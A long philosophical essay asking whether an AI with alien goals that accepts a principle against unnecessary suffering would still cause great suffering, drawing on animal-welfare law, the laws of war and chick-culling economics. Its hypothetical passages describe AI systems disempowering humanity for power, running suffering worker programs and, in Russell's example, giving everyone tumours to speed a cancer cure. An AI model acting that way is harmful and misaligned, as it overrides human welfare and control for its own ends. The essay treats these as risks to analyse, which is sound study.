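Later in the story, the Babyeaters try to persuade the humans to eat their own children, using arguments they think should convince any species. One is that having many children and eating most of them speeds up evolution, which helps a species survive. But the Babyeaters could easily speed up evolution further by having thousands of children each instead of hundreds, and they have never done so. They also ate their children for millions of years before they knew about evolution. So faster evolution probably isn't their real reason. This suggests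 we can test a claim that suffering is necessary for some end by asking whether those who make it would change what they do if they found a better way to achieve that end.

Humans then meet the Superhappies, who have far better technology and have eliminated bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles among themselves. They are distressed that humans still allow these things, especially in children, and they see humans much as humans see the Babyeaters. The humans are reluctant to give up their pain because they fear losing other things they value along with it. Even the Superhappies put up with some pain, since they share the feelings of others, including the suffering of other species. They have kept this ability, although they say they would remove it if they met a species they couldn't repair.

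The Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans would no longer feel pain, Babyeater children would no longer suffer, and in return the humans and Superhappies would adopt a painless version of baby-eating. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, the crew wants to keep human life as it is, including its pain, so they make the star of a human colony explode to cut the Superhappies off from humanity. The explosion kills everyone who can't leave in time.

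The Babyeaters illustrate how a mind could find horrifying suffering necessary without being stupid or insincere, though a story can't establish whether any such species exists. They are cruel only by human standards. All three species could agree to the principle in the same words and still disagree about the children, because they disagree about what the suffering is for.

### Would understanding suffering change the agent's ends?

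Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks an agent that doesn't know what agony feels like is ignorant of a basic feature of the natural world, and so isn't really superintelligent. He thinks a paperclip maximiser would stop if it truly understood agony, just as someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine would stop if they understood the second law of thermodynamics.

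A paperclip maximiser may have no reason to find out what agony feels like, just as a chess program doesn't need to know how losing feels. Refusing to call it superintelligent for that reason wouldn't make it less dangerous. If it did feel agony, it would presumably want its own agony to end, but Pearce needs something like Nagel's step to conclude that it would also want to end everyone else's.

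The utilitarian superintelligence is a bigger problem for Pearce, because it already counts everyone's suffering as bad. It might understand agony completely and still decide that 10^14 lives a second matter more. Pearce would probably say that nobody who understood agony could make that trade. Sotala and Gloor quote him as saying that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. But this is a view about how suffering compares with happiness, and not everyone who has suffered terribly shares it.

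Pearce's views about consciousness also limit his argument, because they imply that a digital superintelligence could never acquire the understanding that is supposed to reform it. In posts from 2025 collected on HedWeb, he describes digital computers as zombies that cannot "wake up". His reason, in summary, is "No binding = no mind", where binding is the joining of separate features, such as a colour and a shape, into a single experience.

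Petersen has a more detailed argument that a superintelligence might revise its ends, and it doesn't require the machine to feel anything. He starts by observing that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or whether paperclips count if they are only 20 nanometres long or there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

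Petersen argues that a machine can correct its own goal by seeking coherence. It tries to fit its beliefs and possible goals into a consistent whole, without treating any of them as beyond revision. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want. His proposal responds to the worry that such correction is impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary.

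Petersen then argues that coherence extends beyond a single agent. Someone with Future-Tuesday-Indifference makes plans that set her against her future self, which he counts as incoherent. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy itself, split and swap memories, so a machine will see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. It will also see itself as continuing the projects of its designers, who would want paperclips that people can use. Since the designers' goals are bound up with other people's, the machine will look for coherence among the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks looking for that coherence plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

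The last steps of Petersen's argument are the weakest. My goals can differ greatly from a stranger's even if no sharp line separates them, just as day differs from night. A machine could also make a set of conflicting goals coherent by dropping most of them. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he allows that a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal might never need to learn anything about its ends.

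If Petersen is right, alien goals are less likely than they seem. But his argument doesn't rule them out, and a machine without them might still build the suffering robots. Petersen suggests that both Kant's ethics and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism could be seen as reasoning impartially about everyone's goals. A machine that reasoned its way to utilitarianism could also decide to build those robots if it accepted Bostrom's estimate.

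### Is suffering efficient, and how much of it could there be?

Another objection is that suffering is rarely the best means to anything. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". They factory-farm animals because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they might stop if a cheap substitute existed. A superintelligence would be better than we are at finding efficient methods, so perhaps its methods would not involve suffering.

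In the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue, a sceptic called Alice makes a similar point about the competing research teams. She says competition wastes energy, so an AI would presumably replace it with something more orderly. It might even calculate the best solution mathematically instead of using trial and error. Her opponent, Brian, answers that methods modelled on evolution are widely useful and that other methods can't always replace them. He also finds it hard to believe that an AI could solve many messy, data-heavy problems without simulating them in detail, and he doubts that suffering requires competition.

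Alice may be right about many kinds of work. But a desire for efficiency won't prevent threats that rely on suffering to be effective, and West admits that it could lead to game worlds full of characters who can suffer. Where suffering is inefficient, the principle makes no difference, since the agent would have avoided the suffering anyway.

Carl Shulman suggests that if pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could lead a civilisation to create more happiness than suffering overall. This wouldn't necessarily reduce the amount of suffering, though, and a paperclip maximiser would have no such preference.

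The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more of them an agent will create by accident. In his dialogue, Tomasik takes seriously the theory that consciousness is the broadcasting of selected information throughout a system. Brian points out that news media and stock exchanges do something similar, and he says he doesn't know whether they are conscious. But suffering may require something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested. On that view, most worker programs would feel nothing. If Pearce is right about binding, no program on an ordinary digital computer would feel anything.

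A strict requirement would make accidental suffering much rarer. It would do less to prevent suffering that the agent causes because it needs minds like ours, perhaps to run a very detailed simulation or make a threat. If suffering is impossible in computers, simulated minds would not suffer, but humans and animals still could.

Uncertainty about what can suffer can also lead an agent to cause gratuitous suffering without knowing it. If it is mistaken about which of its workers can suffer, it may choose the more painful of two equally good plans while believing that neither hurts anyone.

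### Agents that want several things

Even if causing suffering would help an agent achieve one of its goals, its other goals may give it reason not to. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, power might be useful to most artificial agents, but it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity to get it. They would do so only if they cared far too little about the harm, or if they valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping".

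The utilitarian superintelligence is a clear case of rapid swamping. It cares about its workers, but there are so many potential lives that they outweigh almost any number of workers. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect agents this dramatically misaligned. If he is right, we have good reason to think the danger is less likely than it looks, though still possible.

In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living human several kinds of tumour, because testing drugs on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad thinks a system that understood morality as well as today's language models do would be unlikely to act like this. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research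 if it were a superintelligence with this goal. It said it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives efficiently, "not to create unnecessary harm".

What a model writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do in a real one. In Russell's story, the tumours are necessary if the goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because no gentler method is as fast. A system with only that goal could have promised never to create unnecessary harm, as the model did in its refusal, and then given everyone cancer. To refuse, it has to want something else as well, such as keeping people healthy in the meantime, and want it enough to accept a slower cure.

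## What the principle has protected among humans: farm animals and soldiers

Agents with alien goals are still hypothetical, but people have long applied the principle against unnecessary suffering to victims whose interests conflict with their own. Laws use it to protect animals from their owners and soldiers from their enemies. In both cases, someone had to decide what the suffering must be necessary for.

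### Sawing off horns in Norfolk

In October 1888 a Norfolk farmer named Wiley had the horns of thirty-two oxen cut off close to the skull. Two of his men held each animal's head while a third sawed through the horns with a common saw. One of the men said you could have heard the animals a mile off, and that he would never do it again. Some animals from an earlier batch still had pus running down their cheeks after twenty-five days.

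A man named Ford prosecuted Wiley under the cruelty statute of 1849. The local magistrates dismissed the case, and Ford appealed to the High Court in London, where the Queen's Bench Division decided the appeal in *Ford v. Wiley* (1889).

Wiley's side did not deny that the operation was very painful. They said hornless cattle fattened faster, could not gore each other, took up less room and sold for one or two pounds more. They also claimed no other known method would achieve these results. If that was true, Wiley had a good defence under the gentlest-means reading, on which suffering is necessary if no gentler plan serves the end as well.

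The two judges, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins, doubted that dehorning was needed even to keep cattle from injuring each other. Farmers in England and Wales had managed without it for about twenty years. Veterinary surgeons testified that cutting off just the tips of the horns stopped cattle from butting, and a farmer who wanted hornless cattle could buy a naturally hornless breed for slightly more. But neither alternative would have served Wiley's ends quite as well, because cattle with blunted horns would not sell as hornless ones and the naturally hornless breed would have reduced his profit.

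The judges therefore needed a further reason to rule against Wiley. Coleridge held that suffering is not necessary merely because an owner has no other way to get the same result: "There must be proportion between the object and the means." Hawkins agreed, adding that an owner should give up even a legitimate aim if any reasonable person could see that the suffering clearly outweighed it. A painful operation was lawful only if it had an adequate purpose, there was no reasonable and less painful way to achieve it, and the pain was proportionate. The judges held that the magistrates should have convicted Wiley.

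Hawkins also refused to let an owner's sincere opinion settle the matter. He accepted that a reasonable mistake about the facts might be a defence, for example if the owner had good grounds to think his cattle were dangerous. But an honest, mistaken belief that the law allowed him to cause the pain was no defence. Otherwise, Hawkins said, it would be hard to see where the excuse would end. The argument about alien goals depends on the agent judging necessity by its own ends, which Hawkins did not allow Wiley to do.

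### The same operation in Ireland and Scotland

Other judges had allowed dehorning. The court found it lawful in the Irish case of Callaghan in 1885, on facts Hawkins considered substantially the same. One of the judges, Murphy, reasoned that the pain could not be unnecessary if the operation helped owners get their animals ready for slaughter more quickly or cheaply. In the Scottish case of Renton v Wilson, Lord Young thought the law did not interfere with farmers managing their own affairs to the best of their judgement. Lord McLaren relied partly on the operation being customary in the district.

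Coleridge thought that the Irish and Scottish judges could not have reached these conclusions if they had heard the evidence he had. He may have been partly right, since the Irish chief justice had described the pain as very temporary. But by Murphy's argument, agony was as acceptable as discomfort if it made beef cheaper, so evidence of worse pain would not have answered him. Irish courts also disagreed with each other, since a different one had condemned dehorning in 1884 because convenience and profit were not enough to excuse it.

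The disagreement continued after Ford v Wiley. In the House of Commons in May 1891, according to Hansard, the Norfolk MP Sir Edward Birkbeck pointed out that five Irish judges had just ruled dehorning legal, and he wanted the government to legalise it in England too. The minister, Henry Chaplin, said he was not prepared to legalise an operation that seemed so excruciating. He suggested allowing it on calves up to about six months old, because he believed it caused them little pain.

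The same operation was a crime in England but lawful in Scotland and Ireland, although judges in all three countries agreed that unnecessary cruelty was wrong. They disagreed mostly about whether a farmer's profit justified the pain.

Even the English judges did not ask whether eating oxen was necessary. Coleridge wrote that whatever an animal needs to be "fitted for its ordinary use" may count as necessary, and he considered the castration of bulls lawful because otherwise nobody could keep them. The ordinary use of Wiley's oxen was to be eaten. Wiley lost because a pound or two per animal was too small a gain to justify sawing off their horns. If nobody could have raised cattle for beef without doing so, Coleridge might well have allowed it.

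### The modern British test

In England and Wales, section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if one knew, or ought to have known, that the animal would probably suffer. The considerations that a court should take into account include:

- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering;
- whether the conduct complied with any relevant legislation, licence or official code of practice;
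- whether it had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal;
- whether the suffering was proportionate to the purpose;
- whether the conduct was that of a reasonably competent and humane person.

Avoiding or reducing suffering involves finding gentler means, while legitimacy and proportion concern the end itself, as they did for Coleridge. But the listed purposes are only examples, and the section does not exclude profit or the pleasure of eating meat.

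Official standards can also determine whether suffering counts as necessary before a case reaches court. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, a person would not normally commit an offence if the suffering was an inevitable part of complying with regulations or a code of practice. *One Billion Crimes* (2023), published by the British animal-law organisation A-LAW, describes the offences in the Act as skeletal and the regulations as the flesh on the bones. Whoever writes farm regulations therefore largely decides which suffering on farms counts as necessary. Section 4 does not apply to killing an animal in an "appropriate and humane manner".

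A later amendment shows that Parliament can change which suffering counts as necessary even when the animal suffers just as much. Normally, a person who hurts a dog can point out that he was protecting himself. But if a police officer was using the dog reasonably in the course of duty, the court must now disregard that purpose.

Courts do convict people of this offence. In a review of the Act, the UK government (2010) reported that courts found 896 people guilty of causing unnecessary suffering in 2009, compared with 843 under the older law in 2005.

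### Necessary for a use that nobody needs

Clark thought the principle was empty unless the ends had some weight, so these convictions would not have reassured him much. In *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"*, he listed some ends that do not count, such as impressing a friend, showing that humans are superior or satisfying a minor whim for some food. He called it wanton to torture an animal for any of these, even if the end could not be achieved without the suffering.

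With these ends excluded, Clark thought the principle required people to become vegetarian at the very least. He noted that even without mentioning a right to life, it proves more than conventional moralists are willing to accept. His reading needs a separate argument about which purposes are good enough to justify suffering, because the principle doesn't provide one.

In *Animals as Property* (1996), Francione objected to how the law applies the principle. He argued that once the law accepts a way of using animals, it treats anything that facilitates that use as necessary. He wrote that almost every American state's anticruelty statute specifically exempted practices such as farming, experiments and hunting. Even without an exemption, prosecutors often had to prove malice, which is very hard when the defendant followed accepted industry practice.

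Francione (2022) argues in *Animal welfare and society* that people ask whether the suffering of farm animals is necessary "given a use that is not necessary", rather than whether it is necessary at all. He thinks this is because animals are property. An owner spends money on an animal's comfort as long as it pays, and welfare laws mostly require what a well-informed owner would have done anyway. For example, many countries require slaughterhouses to stun large animals before killing them, but slaughterhouses would have good reason to do this without any law, because a conscious animal can injure workers and damage its own carcass.

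If Francione is right, these laws add little for the same reason that the principle adds little to a maximiser's plans, since both mostly rule out suffering that doesn't benefit whoever causes it. He estimates that people kill about 80 billion land animals and at least a trillion sea animals for food each year, although he allows that a few of the sea animals, such as clams, may not be sentient.

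Francione exaggerates a little about the courts. In the 1996 essay he quotes Coleridge's remark about an animal's ordinary use and gives dehorning as an example of what the law will call necessary. But Coleridge made the remark while ruling that dehorning was cruel. His judgment shows that a court can weigh a farmer's reasons and find them too slight. It doesn't refute Francione's main point, though, because Coleridge weighed only the extra profit from dehorning and did not question raising oxen for food.

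### The bans and where they stop

The political theorist Robert Garner defends reform within the present system, and he debated Francione in their book *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). People who share his view can reply that as opinions about what is necessary have changed, the principle has helped bring about bans. The 2006 Act prohibits animal fights and most docking of dogs' tails. It also prohibits non-medical procedures that interfere with an animal's bones or sensitive tissues, unless regulations exempt them. The European Union has banned conventional battery cages for hens. The Canadian research guidelines discussed by Fox do not allow surgeons to paralyse an animal and operate without an anaesthetic.

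Even Fox, who thinks the distinction between necessary and unnecessary suffering is empty, credits Canada with improving the lives of some research animals, at least where scientists are publicly accountable for what they do. He attributes this to a more caring attitude among scientists rather than to the concept of necessity.

The details of the bans support Fox's explanation. A vet may still certify a puppy for docking if it is likely to work in law enforcement, pest control, shooting or a few other jobs, so the ban mainly prevents docking for looks rather than docking that people think is useful. The European Union gave egg producers twelve years to give up battery cages, and it still allows "enriched" cages, which Francione says even very conservative welfare groups do not consider much better.

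The ban on animal fights goes further than the gentlest-means reading, which would permit them. Two dogs cannot fight without hurting each other, so the suffering is necessary for anyone whose goal is to watch a dog fight. To ban fights, Parliament had to decide that watching one is not worth the suffering. This was presumably easy because most voters don't want to watch one.

Francione also favours bans. He thinks prohibiting an experiment outright gives animals at least one interest that nobody may trade away, whereas requiring larger cages does not. But he expects owners to resist such bans because they cost more, and he sees no evidence that ordinary anticruelty laws lead to them. His disagreement with Garner is therefore partly about history, and it is hard to settle because growing concern for animals could have produced both the anticruelty laws and the later bans.

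The people who made these decisions did not use the animals themselves. The judges in Ford v Wiley did not stand to lose a pound or two on every ox, and most members of Parliament do not bet on dog fights.

### One object for two armies

No outside party of this kind has authority over two countries at war, and each country's goal is to defeat the other. If each side judged suffering by its own war aims, a country fighting for its survival could call almost anything necessary.

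The delegates who drew up the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 found a way around this. The Declaration itself banned only small projectiles, under 400 grammes, that explode or carry inflammable substances. Its preamble has lasted longer. Meyrowitz, in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, quotes the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The only legitimate object of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
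2. To do this, it is enough to disable as many men as possible.
3. Weapons that uselessly increase the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond this object.
4. Using such weapons is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

An ordinary bullet can put a soldier out of the fight. One that explodes inside him makes him suffer more without making him any less able to fight. Here the gentlest-means test takes putting him out of the fight as the end, so both armies can apply it without agreeing about who deserves to win.

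The rule became part of the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, and then of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Its Article 35 prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Meyrowitz points out that the French phrase behind this, *maux superflus*, covers needless deaths and damage as well as suffering.

Meyrowitz asks what the suffering is supposed to be necessary for. He explains that lawyers stopped using the "object of war" as the standard because people could stretch its meaning indefinitely. They could not use the justice of each side's cause either, because the law of war treats both sides as equals. The Protocol instead uses the "definite military advantage" that an attack offers, which is a much smaller goal than victory and so can make much less suffering necessary.

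In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as harm greater than what is unavoidable in achieving legitimate military objectives. It counted the ban on weapons that cause such suffering among the rules it called "intransgressible". IALANA (2016), an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, reports that the Red Cross welcomed this description. But the Court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so even this rule's application became uncertain when the goal was important enough.

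Meyrowitz says an army must give up a prohibited weapon even though it may offer an advantage that lawful means cannot, and even if that advantage could decide the war. He therefore rejects the view of some military experts that the law of war merely forbids wasted effort. Once states have banned a type of weapon because it causes unnecessary suffering, a commander cannot justify using it on the grounds that it would be useful in a particular battle.

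These bans therefore go beyond the reasoning of 1868. If a weapon gives an army an advantage that no gentler means can provide, the suffering it causes is necessary on the gentlest-means reading. A state that gives up the weapon accepts a worse chance of winning in order to prevent suffering, which a maximiser would not do.

### An attempt to measure it in hospitals

In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to define unnecessary suffering without mentioning military ends. Its surgeon Robin Coupland observed in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998) that nobody had ever had an objective way to tell which weapons broke the rule. States usually banned particular technologies, which designers could work around. For example, states banned dum-dum bullets in 1899 because the soft tip splays open and makes a large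 wound, but a legal bullet can make an equally large wound if it travels faster.

The SIrUS Project, named after the initials of the legal phrase, started from the injuries instead. A group of experts combined military medical publications with a Red Cross database of 26,636 people admitted to hospital with war wounds. They wanted to know what bullets, fragments and blasts normally do to people. Among 8,295 patients whose wounds had been graded, the first wound was in the most severe grade for 8.3 per cent of those hit by fragments and 9.9 per cent of those hit by bullets. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.0 per cent of those with fragment wounds and 4.6 per cent with bullet wounds died there.

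The experts treated these effects as a baseline and proposed four criteria. A weapon would cause unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably had any of these effects:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25 per cent of victims in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital;
- wounds of the most severe grade;
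- injuries for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Coupland reported that every weapon states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. For example, blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, cause a specific disability, and even the best hospitals cannot successfully treat the damage to the retina.

The criteria are much easier to apply than the original rule, but they measure how unusual and severe an injury is, which may have little to do with whether it was necessary. If a soldier shoots someone with an ordinary rifle for no military reason, the suffering is unnecessary, yet the rifle meets none of the criteria. A weapon that killed 30 per cent of its victims in the field would meet at least one, even if no less harmful weapon could stop an invasion.

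The baseline also relies on an earlier judgement about which weapons are acceptable. A Red Cross film, *The SIrUS project* (1998), presented the effects of "legitimate and conventional weapons" as the yardstick. Coupland left out buried antipersonnel mines, although armies used them widely, because they reliably cause a specific and disabling injury. He may have been right to exclude them, but the hospital records alone could not justify that choice. The more often armies use a cruel weapon, the more normal its effects will look, unless someone has already excluded it from the baseline.

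Doctors were enthusiastic, and the World Medical Association (1998) adopted a resolution in support, but governments objected, mainly because the criteria deliberately left out military advantage. In 1999 the Red Cross added it back, proposing that states weigh a weapon's effects against its military usefulness and ask whether other lawful means could serve the same purpose. It also held an expert meeting on the project, and *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists twenty participating states, including the United States, Russia and China. The Red Cross eventually withdrew the criteria, and the World Medical Association rescinded its resolution in 2008.

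One definition of unnecessary suffering did not depend on the goals of the people causing it, but it needed their agreement, and they wanted their goals taken into account.

### When an army decides what is necessary

Hayashi (2017), in *Military necessity*, explains why necessity alone protects so little. Whether an act is militarily necessary depends on how well it serves a particular military goal in the circumstances. For example, Hayashi observes that the Allies' 1944 bombing of the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy was arguably more necessary if they wanted to capture the hill than if they wanted to draw German forces away from the beachhead at Anzio.

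The law of war is not meant to help either side win, so there is no reason for it to require armies to do what is militarily necessary or to stop them from wasting effort. Hayashi says that if lawmakers had considered only military necessity, the law would consist entirely of permissions. The prohibitions come mainly from other considerations, especially humanity. One of his examples is a soldier in a French village who shouted into a cellar instead of throwing bombs into it. Bombs would presumably have been safer for the soldier, so his choice required some concern for the people inside.

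Hayashi also describes *Kriegsräson*, the doctrine that military necessity overrides any rule of war that conflicts with it. It was influential among German military and international lawyers until the end of the Second World War. A general who believes it can profess every rule and then break any that stands in the way of his goal. Such a general is probably the closest that real people have come to the agent with alien goals, although that agent does not even need to break the rule against unnecessary suffering.

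Tribunals rejected the doctrine after the war. Today an army can plead necessity only where a rule expressly allows it. The measure must be necessary for a specific military purpose, and both the measure and the purpose must otherwise be lawful. It must do the least harm of the measures reasonably available, and that harm must not be disproportionate to the gain. Requiring a lawful purpose prevents an army from justifying the cruelty it wants by choosing a purpose that makes it necessary.

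The tribunals were more lenient about mistakes. In 1944 German forces burned and devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. The American tribunal at Nuremberg found evidence that this had not been militarily necessary, but it did not convict the accused on this charge because he had honestly believed it was. An agent that sincerely followed such a rule but misjudged what its plans required could cause a great deal of needless suffering and still be acquitted.

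Meyrowitz thinks that military necessity must justify even an act that no specific rule forbids. Hayashi counts him among several authorities who hold this view, but thinks that an act the rules permit does not become unlawful just because it was militarily pointless. If Hayashi is right, soldiers owe most of their protection to the specific bans that states have agreed to, and much less to any general rule against needless harm.

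### What made it possible for enemies to agree

States were able to agree to these bans partly because giving up a weapon such as the exploding bullet also spared their own soldiers from it. Russia had developed such a bullet in the 1860s, and it proposed the conference at St Petersburg because it did not want to use the bullet or let others use it. Military men also helped write these rules. Meyrowitz reports that they made up eighteen of the thirty-two members of the second conference on the laws of war, which Russia convened in Brussels in 1874.

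Cattle have nothing to offer in return for restraint, and the farmers of Norfolk did not have to worry that an ox would retaliate. Any protection the oxen had came from the sympathy of people like Hawkins, who thought that anyone who could read the evidence without being moved must be devoid of pity. That sympathy was enough to deny farmers a pound or two on each animal, but it has not stopped people from eating beef.

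An agent with alien goals may be subject to neither kind of pressure. If it is far more powerful than its victims, it has no reason to fear retaliation. If it cannot suffer, nobody can win it over by promising to spare it pain. Because it accepts the principle, it may have some aversion to causing suffering, but that aversion may be weaker than a human judge's sympathy for an ox.

The solution of 1868 would also be hard to repeat. The two armies had opposed ends, but both needed to disable enemy soldiers to achieve them. The delegates could therefore make this the only legitimate aim in war without settling the rest of the quarrel. Perhaps every powerful agent needs energy and materials, as Bostrom argues, and one could try to make acquiring them the only legitimate aim. But disabling a soldier has a clear stopping point, while acquiring energy and materials has none for an agent that wants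 as many paperclips as possible.

In one respect, the human record probably understates how much protection the principle can give. People often break rules they accept, through anger, laziness or neglect. An agent that always acted on the principle would not do this, and it would choose the gentler of two equally good methods without courts forcing it to. But most of the animals people kill for food die in the course of uses the law accepts, so better obedience to the same rule would not help them much.

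Several powerful agents that could harm each other might well agree on limits, as states did. Such an agreement would protect the agents and anyone they cared about. If one agent found it efficient to run workers who suffer, the others would have no reason to object unless they cared about those workers or feared being treated the same way.

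## When avoiding suffering has a price: tie-breakers and weights

The factory maximiser kept plan A, with its million units of suffering, because plan B yielded 0.1 less output. Most people would call that a terrible trade-off. This suggests a way to answer the argument about alien goals without changing the agent's existing goals. If avoiding most suffering means sacrificing as little as it does in the factory, an agent only has to care about suffering slightly to avoid it.

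The reply assumes that the agent will pay something, and an agent can accept the principle against unnecessary suffering without paying anything. It might treat suffering as a tie-breaker, a concern that decides only between plans that serve its other ends equally well. Or it might put a positive weight on suffering, w, and choose the plan with the highest value of

output − w × suffering.

The agent will change to a gentler plan if w is greater than the output lost divided by the suffering prevented. For the four factory plans, the thresholds are:

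| Change of plan | Output lost | Suffering prevented | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From C to A | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |
| From A to B | 0.1 | 999,990 | about 1/10,000,000 |
| From A to B, if B yielded only 90 | 10 | 999,990 | about 1/100,000 |
| From B to D (doing nothing) | 99.9 | 10 | about 10 |

Any positive weight moves the agent from C to A, just as a tie-breaker would. With the original figures, it then chooses B at any weight between about one ten-millionth and about 10. Two agents could therefore run the factory the same way even if one cared a hundred million times as much about suffering as the other. So when a gentle plan is nearly as good as the best one, it hardly matters how much the agent cares about suffering, as long as it cares more than a tiny amount.

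An agent with a weight of one hundred-millionth counts a million units of suffering as equivalent to 0.01 of output, which is too little to make it give up plan A. It cares somewhat about suffering and never breaks the principle, but in this factory it behaves exactly like an agent that uses suffering only as a tie-breaker.

The thresholds also depend on plan B being available. Without plan B, the agent would choose between plan A and doing nothing. It would do nothing only if its weight were above one ten-thousandth, which is a thousand times the weight it needs to choose B.

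A weight that looks tiny may not be, because its size depends on the units. If one unit of output is a million paperclips, an agent with a weight of one ten-millionth would give up a tenth of a paperclip to prevent one unit of suffering. It is hard to guess whether an alien mind would do that, but there is some evidence about people.

### What people pay to spare a chick

Male chickens of egg-laying breeds don't lay eggs and put on too little meat to be worth raising, so hatcheries kill about seven billion of them a year, usually by grinding them up alive soon after they hatch. Machines can now detect an embryo's sex inside the egg, which lets hatcheries remove the male eggs before they hatch. Farmers get the same hens either way, so the main downside is the extra cost.

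*In-Ovo Sexing*, a guide from Innovate Animal Ag, a nonprofit that promotes the technology, puts the extra cost in the European Union at around €2.50 for a white hen and €1.25 for a brown one. Since about one male hatches for every female, this is roughly the price of sparing one chick. It comes to less than one cent per egg. According to Heute's *Wozu EU-Tierschutzreform, wenn es Ausnahmen geben soll?* (2026), Germans eat about 250 eggs a year each, so the average German could avoid the killing of male chicks for less than €2.50 a year.

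People say they would pay far more. The nonprofit's own survey of American egg buyers found that 71 per cent would pay extra, with a median of about 36 cents per dozen. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Consumer Attitudes On In-Ovo Egg Sexing*, the average was 65 cents per dozen.

Retailers have been less willing to pay. In AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU*, Jörg Hurlin, the head of one machine maker, says that big American retailers like the idea but won't pay extra for it. Poultry World's *In-ovo sexing in the poultry sector is gaining traction* reported in 2025 that Britain already had a machine, but retailers and egg producers had not taken up hens from sexed eggs. French law requires hatcheries to stop culling, and supermarkets had agreed to help cover the cost of about €40 million a year, well under a euro per person in France, but aviNews reports that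 they pulled out during a price war.

Adoption has still been fast in Europe. *In-Ovo Sexing: Market Penetration and Forecast* (2026), a survey by the same nonprofit, estimates that 40 per cent of the European Union's commercial laying hens in June 2026 came from eggs sexed in this way, up from 34 per cent in April 2025. These estimates rely mostly on figures from the machine makers. Laws explain much of the growth, since Germany and France have banned culling and Italy's ban starts in January 2027. But Norway has reached about 52 per cent and Switzerland at least 85 per cent without a ban. In the United States the figure is below 1 per cent.

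Robert Yaman, who runs Innovate Animal Ag, told AgFunderNews that ordinary American egg producers will adopt the machines if they become as cheap as sorting chicks by hand. In other words, he expects these producers to treat the chicks' suffering as a tie-breaker. Two premium brands, NestFresh and Vital Farms, are absorbing the extra cost for now. They seem to give that suffering a positive weight, although NestFresh also says the label strengthens its image as an ethical brand.

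In the American survey, only 11 per cent of egg buyers knew that hatcheries kill male chicks, so most people who buy the cheaper eggs have never weighed the lower price against a chick's death. Their purchases therefore don't show that they value a chick at less than €2.50. A supermarket that pays for the machines alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a ban makes all supermarkets pay. This could explain why 75 per cent of people in a large European study found the killing unacceptable while their shops argued over fractions of a cent. In Norway and Switzerland, fewer people had to agree, because two machines are enough to supply each country.

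A European Commission draft leaked in November 2026 would end routine chick culling across the EU after a five-year transition. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that culling kills about 330 million chicks a year there, and that the Commission expects ending it to add around 0.1 cent to the cost of an egg. The Commission planned to present the proposal on 9 December and could still change it.

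People can sometimes avoid paying for a ban by buying from somewhere else. Hurlin points out that Italian farmers will still be able to import chicks from countries where hatcheries kill the males. About a third of the eggs Germans eat come from abroad, and the campaigners quoted by Heute want the new European rules to cover imports and make no exception for chicks killed to feed other animals.

Chick culling is an imperfect test of how much weight people put on suffering. Grinding presumably kills a chick very quickly, and many people may object to the killing more than to the pain. The machines don't save the males' lives, because hatcheries destroy the male embryos. A German government study found that embryos might feel pain after the thirteenth day of incubation, and several current machines work between days nine and thirteen. Still, the case suggests that people who sincerely dislike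 a practice may leave it in place to save less than a cent per egg, at least until a law makes everyone pay.

### What agents do with new options

As the machines improve, the price of sparing a chick should fall. More generally, a more capable agent has more plans to choose from. For a fixed level of output, the least suffering it needs to cause can't rise, because the old plans are still available, and it may fall, because a new plan may cause less. But the agent might use its new options to produce more rather than to reduce suffering.

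Suppose the agent running the factory gives suffering a weight of one millionth. It chooses plan B and causes 10 units of suffering. Its engineers then invent two new plans. Plan E yields 100 and causes 5 units of suffering, so it is better than B in both respects. Plan F yields 200 and causes 3,000,000 units of suffering. The agent values F at 200 − 3 = 197 and E at just under 100, so it picks F.

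The agent now causes 300,000 times as much suffering because it no longer settles for 100, even though it cares about suffering as much as before and could now produce 100 with less of it. It would prefer plan E only if its weight on suffering were above about one thirty-thousandth.

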